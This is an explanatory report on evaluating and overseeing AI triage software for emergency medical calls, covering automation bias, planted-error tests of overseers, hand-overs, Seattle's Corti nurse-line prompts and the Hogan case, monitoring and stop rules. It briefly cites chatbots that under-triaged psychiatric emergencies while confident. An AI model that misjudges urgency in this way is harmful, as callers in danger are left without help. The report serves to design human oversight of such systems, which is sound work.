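Neither trial tested stroke alerts. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) tested stroke software on past Danish calls. The software recognised 63.0% of strokes, while call-takers recognised 52.7%, according to NeuroNews International's *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers in identifying stroke*. About a quarter of the software's alerts were right.

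*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that detects strokes from call transcripts and patients' medical histories. It had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 79.6%, and it detected 9 of 14 strokes that Norwegian call-takers had missed. Strokes made up 23% of the sample, so 54% of the alerts were right. On a line where 1% of calls concern a stroke, only about 4% of the software's alerts would be right. It would need a much higher specificity before a live trial, because call-takers would otherwise have good reason to ignore it.

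### Accepting wrong advice

People can also trust software too much, which researchers call automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error: following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. On an emergency line, a call-taker might accept the software's label of "panic attack" for a man with crushing chest pain, or stop asking about breathing because no alert has appeared.

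Most of the recent evidence comes from clinicians looking at written cases or images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

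Overall accuracy can improve even when an AI system leads some people to abandon correct answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions before and after showing them an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI system was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a source supported the wrong one, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought no source did.

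Explanations may lead call-takers to accept more true alerts, but also more false ones, so adding them is a doubtful remedy for ignored alerts. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when they saw a visual explanation. If a stroke alert displays the caller's words that triggered it, the evaluator should include some alerts whose quoted words sound convincing but come from a bystander or a transcription error.

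Asking staff whether they trust the software is not enough to test whether they catch its errors. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations on average but still accepted half of them.

Copenhagen's call-takers received alerts that were usually false, and accepting one meant sending a scarce physician-staffed vehicle, whereas these clinicians received mammogram suggestions that were mostly right and took no effort to accept. This suggests that voice agents that rarely make mistakes are difficult to oversee, because an overseer who has approved 200 correct decisions in a row may pay little attention to the next one.

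### Comparing forms of oversight

"A human in the loop" can describe very different jobs. For each one, the evaluator should check whether the overseer has enough time, the right information and real authority to act.

| Form of oversight | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | As long as the caller can safely wait | Often only a summary written by the software | Weak in practice if staff must justify every refusal |
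| Watching several calls | Seconds, if no other call needs attention | Live audio from one call and text from the others | Requires a way to cut into the call at once |
| Taking over on request | None until the agent or the caller asks | Whatever the agent passes on, plus the caller's answers | Full, once the call arrives |
| Reviewing afterwards | Enough to listen carefully | The whole recording, and sometimes the outcome | Useful to that patient only if the reviewer can quickly ring back or send help |

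When an overseer must approve each decision, she is more likely to notice a wrong disposition if she has formed her own view first. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends an independent first assessment for this reason. On a call, the overseer could listen and choose a priority before seeing the agent's. This takes time, so a service might require it only when the agent proposes a low-urgency disposition, and let the agent send ambulances without waiting for approval.

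Suppose a supervisor watches six calls, and each needs her close attention for 10% of its length. Whenever one call needs her, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the other five does too (1 − 0.9⁵). That chance could be higher during a storm or a major crash, when many callers are in danger at once. A service that wants one supervisor to watch more calls should show that she still catches errors when watching that many.

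Having a human take over on request can work when a caller asks for a person or the agent cannot understand an answer. It does little when the agent is wrong but confident, as the chatbots were in every psychiatric emergency they under-triaged in the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues. The caller may not ask for a person either, since a woman wrongly told that her husband has indigestion may feel relieved.

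If clinicians review a random 5% of calls the next day, their sample will include about 5 of every 100 missed emergencies, probably too late to help those patients. These reviews are useful for finding recurring faults. To protect callers, clinicians would have to review every decision to rate a call low-urgency within minutes of it being made.

Staff's authority to override the software also depends on how managers treat mistakes. If managers question staff about every unnecessary ambulance but never about following the software, staff will learn not to override a low-urgency decision. Lee, Kim and Chang recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and the power to override the software, and that a log record its advice, every override and the final decision. The evaluator can check this log for overrides that raise the urgency and overrides that lower it. If staff almost never override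 the software, it may be very accurate, or they may have stopped checking.

### When people and software miss the same emergencies

A maker can estimate the share of emergencies that both the software and its overseer will miss by multiplying their miss rates, but only if their errors are independent. This means the overseer is just as likely to miss an emergency whether or not the software missed it.

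An earlier Copenhagen study shows how misleading this assumption can be. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the software on recordings of 918 cardiac arrest calls from 2014 and compared its results with what the call-takers had recognised at the time:

| | Software recognised | Software missed | All arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
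| Call-taker recognised | 655 | 10 | 665 |
| Call-taker missed | 117 | 136 | 253 |
| All arrests | 772 | 146 | 918 |

The call-takers missed 27.6% of the cardiac arrests and the software missed 15.9%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 4.4% of arrests, or about 40. They both missed 136, or 14.8%. The correct calculation multiplies the software's miss rate by the share of its missed arrests that the call-takers also missed (15.9% × 136/146).

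Even the combined miss rate of 14.8% assumes that call-takers would act on every alert. It would be about 21% if they acted on half of the alerts for the 117 arrests that only the software recognised, and would stay at 27.6% if they ignored all of those alerts.

The errors overlap partly because the call-taker and the software hear the same conversation. *When the machine is wrong* (Nikolaj Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examined the cardiac arrests that the software missed during the later trial. The caller described a completely different condition in 31% of them and reported normal breathing in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%. These problems would mislead a person too. The software also depended on the call-taker's questions, so if the call-taker didn't ask something, both lacked the answer.

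The table may overstate the overlap, because the software analysed the whole recording, including any CPR instructions that revealed the call-taker's decision. This might partly explain why it missed only ten of the arrests that call-takers recognised.

A person overseeing a voice agent will be more useful if she has information the agent lacks or cannot use well. She could listen to the caller's voice instead of reading the transcript, look up earlier calls from the same address, or ask about breathing again in different words. A second language model reading the same transcript would miss many of the same problems as the first.

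### A test with planted errors

Evaluators can test human oversight directly by inserting known errors into the software's output and counting how many the overseer catches. They should do this in simulated calls, where a wrong decision cannot hurt anyone. Staff should know that a test will contain errors, but not which calls have them or how many there are.

The errors should come from the hazard analysis and from mistakes the software has made in earlier tests. They should include:

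- a disposition that is too low, such as self-care for a woman with signs of a stroke;
- a missing alert, so that the overseer has to notice the emergency without a prompt;
- a false alert, to see whether she sends an ambulance that nobody needs;
- a transcript that reverses a fact the caller states clearly in the audio;
- a wrong decision with a fluent and convincing explanation.

Most calls in the test should contain no error, because overseers will be far more alert if half the calls contain one than they would be in normal work. But a realistic error rate makes the test long. If one call in 50 contains an error, a test with 60 errors needs 3,000 calls. At four minutes per call, that is 200 hours of listening one call at a time, or 10 hours each for 20 overseers. To save time, a service could run part of the test at a higher error rate, then check whether overseers catch a smaller share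 of errors when errors are rare.

For each error, the evaluator should measure the time from when the overseer could first have noticed it to when she takes an action that would help the caller. Showing concern or writing a note in the log doesn't count. If the caller says "he's not breathing" at 40 seconds and the overseer takes over at 95 seconds, the delay is 55 seconds.

The workload should vary, because people are especially likely to skip checking automated advice when they are mentally overloaded, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes in summarising earlier research. The evaluator can randomly assign overseers to watch different numbers of calls, and repeat the test at the start and end of a shift. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

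| Calls watched at once | Errors caught within 30 seconds | Errors caught later | Errors never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 of 60 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 42 of 60 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 24 of 60 | 12 | 24 |

If the safety case assumes that overseers catch 80% of errors within 30 seconds, these results rule out watching six calls at once, and watching three looks unsafe. Even the 85% catch rate for one call is uncertain, because with 60 errors the true rate could be from about 73% to 93%. The range would be wider if only two or three people had taken the test, since one careless or unusually attentive overseer could change the result.

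The same calls should also go to staff working without the software and to the software working without an overseer. Comparing overseers with unaided staff shows whether the software's advice makes people worse at recognising some emergencies, and comparing them with the software alone shows whether they add anything. *AI Consilium* describes trials in which clinicians with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. The evaluator should count the correct decisions that overseers reversed as well as the errors they caught, because an overseer who catches 10 missed emergencies but cancels 12 ambulances that patients needed makes the service less safe.

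### Testing the hand-over

An overseer who spots an error still has to take over the call. Evaluators should time three steps separately: from the decision to transfer until a person answers, from the answer until that person's first useful question or instruction, and from there until they take the right action. With only the total time, evaluators could miss that a call connected quickly but the person then spent a minute repeating questions.

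The Copenhagen trial gives a rough benchmark for how long a hand-over between people takes. Police there answer emergency calls first, and each medical call starts with a conference between the police and the medical call-taker, which lasted about 15 seconds on average. A voice agent might transfer a call faster, but that would help little if the call-taker then had to ask for the address again.

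To check what information survives, the evaluator can follow each call's critical facts through the transfer. Suppose 50 calls each contain six critical facts, or 300 in total:

| Stage | Facts still correct |
|---|---|
| Caller states them | 300 |
| Agent records them | 285 |
| Overseer's screen shows them | 270 |
| Overseer uses them or confirms them with the caller | 240 |

One fact in five was lost, and half of those were lost after they reached the screen. A shorter summary, with breathing and consciousness at the top, might therefore help more than better speech recognition. The evaluator should also check whether the overseer can see when a caller was unsure. "I think he's breathing" can easily become "breathing: yes", which could stop the overseer from asking again.

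Tests should include some hand-overs under bad conditions. Two agents could request the same overseer at once, the overseer could be busy with another emergency, or the line could drop during the transfer. If nobody answers, the agent needs to keep the caller on the line, try someone else and continue with any instructions it is authorised to give.

The test should also include a software failure. During the Copenhagen trial, call-takers could not tell whether the software was running unless it showed an alert. That suited an experiment, but in normal use a blank screen could reassure a call-taker even though the software has stopped working. The screen should therefore show whether the software is processing the call, and the evaluator should switch the software off partway through some test calls to measure how long staff take to notice.

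## Dividing responsibility and monitoring the system in use

A system can do well in tests before anyone has decided who will watch for harm to callers or who can switch it off. In Seattle, a fire department, an AI company and an ambulance contractor each controlled part of the same service. By 2026, AI had been steering some 911 callers to a nurse line for more than two years, and the city could not say how long those callers then waited for an ambulance.

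### Seattle's AI prompts

The fire department signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019 with Corti, a Danish company whose software had detected cardiac arrests in Danish research. The department first used the AI only to check completed calls, according to Daniel Beekman's Seattle Times article *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026). Live prompts began in December 2023. The software listens to every medical call and shows the call-taker a message when it identifies someone who might be suitable for the nurse line. The call-taker can accept or ignore the suggestion.

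The nurses work in Texas for American Medical Response (AMR), Seattle's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send an Uber to take the caller to a clinic, or order an ambulance. A false prompt in Seattle can delay an ambulance for someone who needs one. The Danish results are weak evidence that this use is safe, because a false cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen could instead send an unnecessary ambulance.

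In a press release from Corti (2024), the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the software with "over 50 percent more referrals" to nurse lines. The department corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026. Neither figure measures whether the additional referrals were appropriate. Sayre had hoped the prompts would make call-takers use the nurse line more consistently, but he said in 2025 that this had not happened. He also said that the system was now validated and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls.

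*10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle’s 911 call triage under scrutiny*, by Beekman, reports that the nurse line received about 8,000 transfers in 2025. If the prompts caused the whole 32% rise and it lasted, about 1,900 of those callers (8,000 × 0.32/1.32) went there because of them. AMR's figures show that nurses sent 59% of callers to hospital by ambulance in 2024. If the same share applies to the extra callers, the prompts may move about 1,100 people a year who still go to hospital by ambulance from the ordinary ambulance queue to the nurses' queue. This is a rough estimate, because other changes could have contributed to the rise and the extra callers may have been less ill than the rest.

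The two queues have different response-time rules. AMR previously had to reach less urgent patients within an hour at least 90% of the time, and it paid almost $1.4 million in penalties for late ambulances in 2021. When the nurse line opened in February 2022, the city exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from any time limit and stopped tracking how long they took. A new five-year contract, signed in September 2025, kept the exemption.

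### Pamela Hogan's ten-hour wait

Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 at 4:18 p.m. on 8 April 2022. Her knees hurt so badly that she could not get out of bed. The call-taker transferred her to the nurse line, where a nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours.

Hogan called 911 four more times that day. When she mentioned that she had congestive heart failure, a call-taker replied, "We're not going to play that game." An ambulance reached her building more than ten hours after her first call, and the crew left three minutes later, apparently without seeing her. By then, AMR had sent ambulances to about three dozen patients who had called after her but had not gone through the nurse line. Someone found her dead in her apartment six weeks later.

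Her call came 20 months before the live prompts began, so her death is not evidence against the AI. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, wrongly links the software to a wrongful death lawsuit. It is unclear whether the delay killed her. Someone used her phone two days later to call her bank and a clinic, there was no autopsy, and the medical examiner gave the cause of death as probable heart disease.

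Her case does show the danger of the route the AI now directs callers to. She had no way to ring the nurse back. The call-takers who answered her later calls could see that she was already waiting but did not reassess her. The exemption that allowed a ten-hour wait still applies.

### The hearing and the evaluation

The department argues that the nurse line protects sicker patients by keeping ambulances free for them. Low-level medical calls rose by 44% between 2017 and 2021. According to AMR, more than a quarter of transfers end without a hospital visit. The nurses can also send a caller back to the fire department if the problem seems urgent, though AMR says this is rare.

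Critics mostly object to the lack of evidence and oversight. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said it was unclear whether the AI was good or bad for callers. Jevan Hutson, who directs a technology law clinic there, said he did not oppose using AI on 911 calls, but he thought the governance did not match the stakes.

The city council's public safety committee questioned fire officials on 8 September 2026. Fire chief Harold Scoggins said that tracking nurse-ordered ambulances was "up to AMR", because those callers were "now out of our system", as Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track the waits and consider a time limit, as some other cities do. AMR would have to agree to any change made before its contract ends, and Scoggins said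 the department had not yet asked AMR.

In May, the department had no figures to share on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers. At the hearing, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating it but gave no details. Sayre is a professor there and has publicly endorsed the product, so the evaluators should be independent of him and publish their plan before they see the results.

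The criticism grew in November, when news broke that a city technology officer had warned the department in 2019 about the risk of bias. She had recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but the precautions "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that experts responded by calling on the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete. They have a good case, because suspending the prompts would leave the nurse line open and call-takers could still transfer callers using their own judgement.

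### What each party can know and control

A sensible division of duties starts with what each party is able to find out and change.

| Party | Can know | Can control | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Errors found by all its customers, and what each update alters | The model, its thresholds and its logs | Warn every service about known faults; announce changes before release |
| Service | Local calls, repeat calls and staffing | Whether to use the software, for what, and on what contract terms | Follow callers to an outcome; publish results; fund the monitoring |
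| Medical director | Which errors are clinically serious | Which patients may go to the nurse line | Approve the criteria; review missed emergencies; halt use if necessary |
| Call-taker | What this caller says, and how | The next question and whether to accept a prompt | Follow the protocol; reassess people who ring again; report odd prompts |
| Contractor | What the nurse decided and when the ambulance arrived | Nurses, ambulances and calls back to waiting patients | Share times and outcomes for every caller; check on those still waiting |
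| Regulator | Patterns across services, if they report incidents | Rules for sale, reporting and recalls | Investigate serious incidents; warn other services |

The service has the widest duties because it chooses the other parties' roles. Seattle could not see AMR's waiting times because it had agreed to a contract that left them out of AMR's monthly reports. AMR also had a financial reason to prefer nurse-ordered ambulances, since it pays no penalty when they are late. A service should not let a contractor run the assessment that determines whether the contractor's own deadlines apply, unless someone else checks the results.

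### The call-taker's "ultimate authority"

When asked about safety, fire officials and Corti both point to the person who takes the call. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard said the dispatcher has "the ultimate authority" and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Scoggins made the same point at the hearing, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026).

This argument is partly right. If a man describes crushing chest pain and the call-taker sends him to a nurse because a message suggested it, she has made an avoidable mistake. Holding her responsible for such decisions gives her a reason to keep listening.

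But she can't judge a prompt well without knowing how often the prompts are wrong, and her department had no outcome figures to give her. She also wouldn't normally learn what happened to the callers she transferred. A caller with a painful knee might meet every criterion for the nurse line and then wait ten hours. Nothing in the call would have given the call-taker a reason to act differently, and she had no say in the contract that allowed the wait. If she were blamed for the wait, she would be in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

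The rise in diversions also weakens the department's defence. If the prompts caused the rise, they changed many decisions, as the department intended. If the department credits the software with those decisions, it cannot attribute the bad ones to call-takers alone.

A fairer approach is to ask, for each error, who could have noticed it in the time available and who could have prevented the harm. In Hogan's case, the nurse could have asked about her medical history. The call-taker who heard about her heart failure could have reassessed her, even though he had no ambulance to send. City and AMR officials could have kept the one-hour limit. One person's mistake doesn't excuse the others, and that would still be true if a prompt had caused the first mistake. Evaluators need to test how often call-takers catch bad prompts rather than infer it from their job title.

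### Who might be liable

Hogan's estate sued Seattle and AMR in 2025, alleging gross negligence. Both defendants argued that too little evidence showed the delay had caused her death. Judge David Keenan of King County Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. He later found that the city had owed Hogan a duty of care, and he declined to rule out the city's responsibility for its contractor's actions, according to Beekman's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour ambulance wait*.

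In the summer of 2026, before trial, the estate dropped its claim against the city and then settled with AMR on confidential terms. No court decided whether anyone had been negligent or had caused her death. A trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts, but these are still a warning that hiring a contractor may not protect a city from liability.

They also fit an earlier decision by Washington's highest court. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), a woman called 911 about her husband's medical emergency and the crew went to the wrong address. The court held that the city owed the couple an ordinary duty of reasonable care. The law differs elsewhere, and some American states give emergency services much more protection from lawsuits.

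A caller who blames an AI prompt for harm would have more to prove. She would have to show that the prompt appeared, that it was wrong, that it influenced the call-taker and that a faster response would have prevented the harm. Without a log of what was on the screen, she might not be able to show even that the prompt appeared. In the United States, she could also try to sue the system's maker for negligence or for selling a defective product, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

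The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. National laws based on it are due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the evidence makes likely. The maker can also be liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

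Liability is a poor substitute for monitoring, because a service still has to detect failures even when a contract decides who pays for them. AMR paid for both the city's defence and the settlement, so the lawsuit cost Seattle's taxpayers nothing. The settlement terms are secret, which makes it harder for other cities to learn from the case.

### Following callers to an outcome

Monitoring should treat a caller as the service's responsibility until she has received care or no longer needs it. For each call, the record should include:

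- the time of the first call, the software version and any prompt;
- whether the call-taker accepted the prompt, and what the nurse decided;
- when an ambulance or other help arrived;
- any repeat call, emergency department visit, hospital admission or death within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

The service needs the same information about callers whose prompts the call-taker ignored and callers who triggered no prompt. Otherwise it can't tell whether the software is flagging the right callers.

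Washington DC has shown that a city can collect much of this. When its 911 nurse line opened in 2018, call-takers' computers randomly selected which eligible callers could choose to speak to a nurse. According to *911 Nurse Triage Line*, by the city government's research team, The Lab @ DC, the trial covered 6,053 callers in about a year, and its planned outcomes included whether callers rang 911 again within six months.

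With the nurse option, 45% of calls ended in an ambulance journey, compared with 73% without it. Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, emergency department visits within 24 hours fell from 29.5% to 25.1%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse triage in 911 call centers drops ambulance dispatches by 41%*. These results met policymakers' original goals. They do not show how many emergencies the nurses missed, because patients who wrongly stayed at home would also have lowered both figures.

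Seattle could test its prompts by hiding a random half of them, as the Copenhagen trial did with its alerts. Comparing the two groups would show how many extra callers the prompts divert, how long those callers wait and how many turn out to have had an emergency.

Linked records can also expose over-triage. *Revision of the Protocol of the Telephone Triage System in Tokyo, Japan* examined 196,119 calls to the city's advice line, which passed 30,556 callers to the ambulance service. Only 485 of the cases coded red were severe or fatal, and the researchers concluded that the protocol needed revision. A service should look for missed emergencies among the other 165,563 callers, whom the line advised against using an ambulance. The study counted a saving of ¥45,000 for each of these callers, assuming that all of them would otherwise have used one.

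**Diverted and abandoned calls.** The clinicians who review missed emergencies should examine every diverted call that led to an urgent ambulance or a death. Calls that end early need their own review. CONFIRE, a California dispatch agency, publishes monthly figures for its 911 nurse line. In October 2025, 126 of its 538 transfers (23%) ended early because the caller hung up, the line dropped or someone declared an emergency. These events should be counted separately, because a nurse who declares an emergency has caught an error, while a caller who hangs up may have found other help, given up or collapsed.

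**Results by group.** The 2019 warning in Seattle covered accents, disabilities and race. Scoggins told the council that the software responds to a caller's pace and tone as well as the words, which makes the warning more pressing. Someone whose speech is slow after a stroke might trigger different prompts than another caller with the same symptoms. The service should compare groups on how often the prompts appear for similar problems, how often call-takers accept them, how long callers wait and how many callers later prove to have had an emergency. Ordinary records can support some of these comparisons. *Telephone triage utilization among patients with limited English proficiency* used them to compare nurse triage for patients with different levels of English at a clinic network whose patients made 67,494 calls in 2013.

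### Incidents, updates and outages

Staff should be able to report a suspicious prompt with one button, without having to prove that it caused harm. The service should also automatically treat some events as incidents, such as when a diverted caller later needs resuscitation or waits longer than the nurse recommended. A reviewer should examine the most serious incidents the same day, and the developer should receive the recording where the law allows. Each report should give the date of the call, the software's role and the version in use. The confusion over Hogan's death shows why the date matters.

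A service should not accept an update until it knows what has changed. The contract should require the developer to give notice, keep the old version available and let the service return to it within minutes. The amount of retesting depends on the change:

| Change | Checks before live use |
|---|---|
| New model, or new instructions for a language model | Repeat the full set of test calls, compare the errors case by case, then run the new version silently |
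| New threshold for prompts | Recalculate missed emergencies and the number of diversions on recent calls |
| New phone system or noise filter | Repeat the speech recognition tests |
| Use on more serious calls | Write a new hazard analysis and safety case, and go through every stage of testing again |
| New waiting limits or fewer nurses | Review whether a wrong prompt has become more dangerous |

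The fourth row applies to the expansion Sayre proposed. Experience with sore throats and bad knees would not show that the software can safely sort patients with chest pain. The last row covers a change that a software team could easily overlook. Removing the time limit on nurse-ordered ambulances made a wrong transfer more dangerous. If software had been making the transfers, the same would have been true even with no change in its accuracy.

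The service should also practise working without the AI, including at its busiest hour. In Seattle, losing the prompts might add about five callers a day to the ordinary ambulance queue, by the rough estimate above. A wider failure could be more serious because the department rebuilt its call-taking process around custom Corti software, so staff should also practise with printed questions. Where a voice agent answers calls by itself, the drill should measure how long callers take to reach a person and how many hang up first.

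### Stop rules

A service should decide in advance which results will make it switch the system off, because after months of work and publicity, the people who chose the system may find a reason to excuse almost any result.

If a caller clearly says that someone is not breathing and the software recommends a nurse, the service should suspend the prompts at once until it understands why, even if the call-taker ignored the recommendation. For less obvious errors, the rule for suspending the prompts has to allow for chance variation in the number of cases. If a service diverts 600 callers every four weeks, which is close to Seattle's rate, and expects 1% of them to need an urgent ambulance within a day, it would expect about six such cases in each period.

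| Stop if a four-week period has at least | Chance of a false stop, if the rate is still 1% | Chance of stopping, if the rate has doubled to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 8% | 76% |
| 12 cases | 2% | 54% |

The stricter rule would stop a safe system about once a year. The looser one would do so about once every four years, but would often take longer to detect a real problem. The service can use the stricter rule if stopping the system only means that call-takers lose a prompt. If the system is an agent that answers a busy line, switching it off could leave callers in a queue, so the service needs spare staff before it can use the stricter rule.

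The rule should name a person who can stop the system immediately, day or night, without needing approval from the developer or the budget office. The medical director is the obvious choice, with a deputy on each shift. Missing data should also trigger a stop. If the contractor hasn't supplied waiting times for a month, the service no longer knows whether diverted callers are safe. The rule should state what evidence would allow a restart, and someone who did not choose the product should review that evidence.

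### Telling callers about the AI

Seattle's fire department did not tell callers, or disclose on its website, that AI was analysing their calls. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed out that people who dial 911 have no alternative. He also argued that anyone wrongly routed away from 911 has a right to know how it happened. The department has since promised to be open about its use of AI.

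The strongest reason not to announce the AI at the start of every emergency call is that a ten-second message would delay chest compressions by ten seconds for every patient in cardiac arrest. The caller could also do little with the information. When a person answers the call and the software only prompts them, the service can inform the public in other ways. Its website should explain what the software does, who supplies it, what happens to the recordings, how accurate it is and how to complain. Callers should also be able to find out afterwards whether a prompt appeared during their call.

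Public review before launch matters too, because callers can't opt out. In 2022, Seattle's auditor reviewed the fire department's dispatch software under the city's surveillance rules (Garcia, *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, 2022). That software recommends which vehicles to send, but the AI that listens to callers had not been through such a review by June 2026. According to The Lab @ DC, activists in Washington DC were concerned that nobody had told them about changes to 911, so the evaluators met with them to discuss their objections before the nurse line opened.

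An agent that talks to callers should say in its first sentence that it is AI, and explain how to reach a person. An executive at Assort Health, which sells AI phone agents to clinics, told Becker's ASC Review that 30% of patients immediately ask for a human when they learn that AI is handling the call. That is the company's own figure for clinic calls, and emergency callers may react differently. A service should still plan for these requests, because concealing the AI to reduce them would be dishonest. At that rate, a line that receives 1,000 calls a day would need staff to take 300 of them.

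The best time to give a caller more detail is when the call is transferred. The call-taker can say that she is passing the call to a nurse, that software suggested the transfer and that she agrees. She should also say how long an ambulance is likely to take if the nurse orders one, and what to do if the patient gets worse. Hogan did not learn that her ambulance would take three to four hours until her third call to 911.
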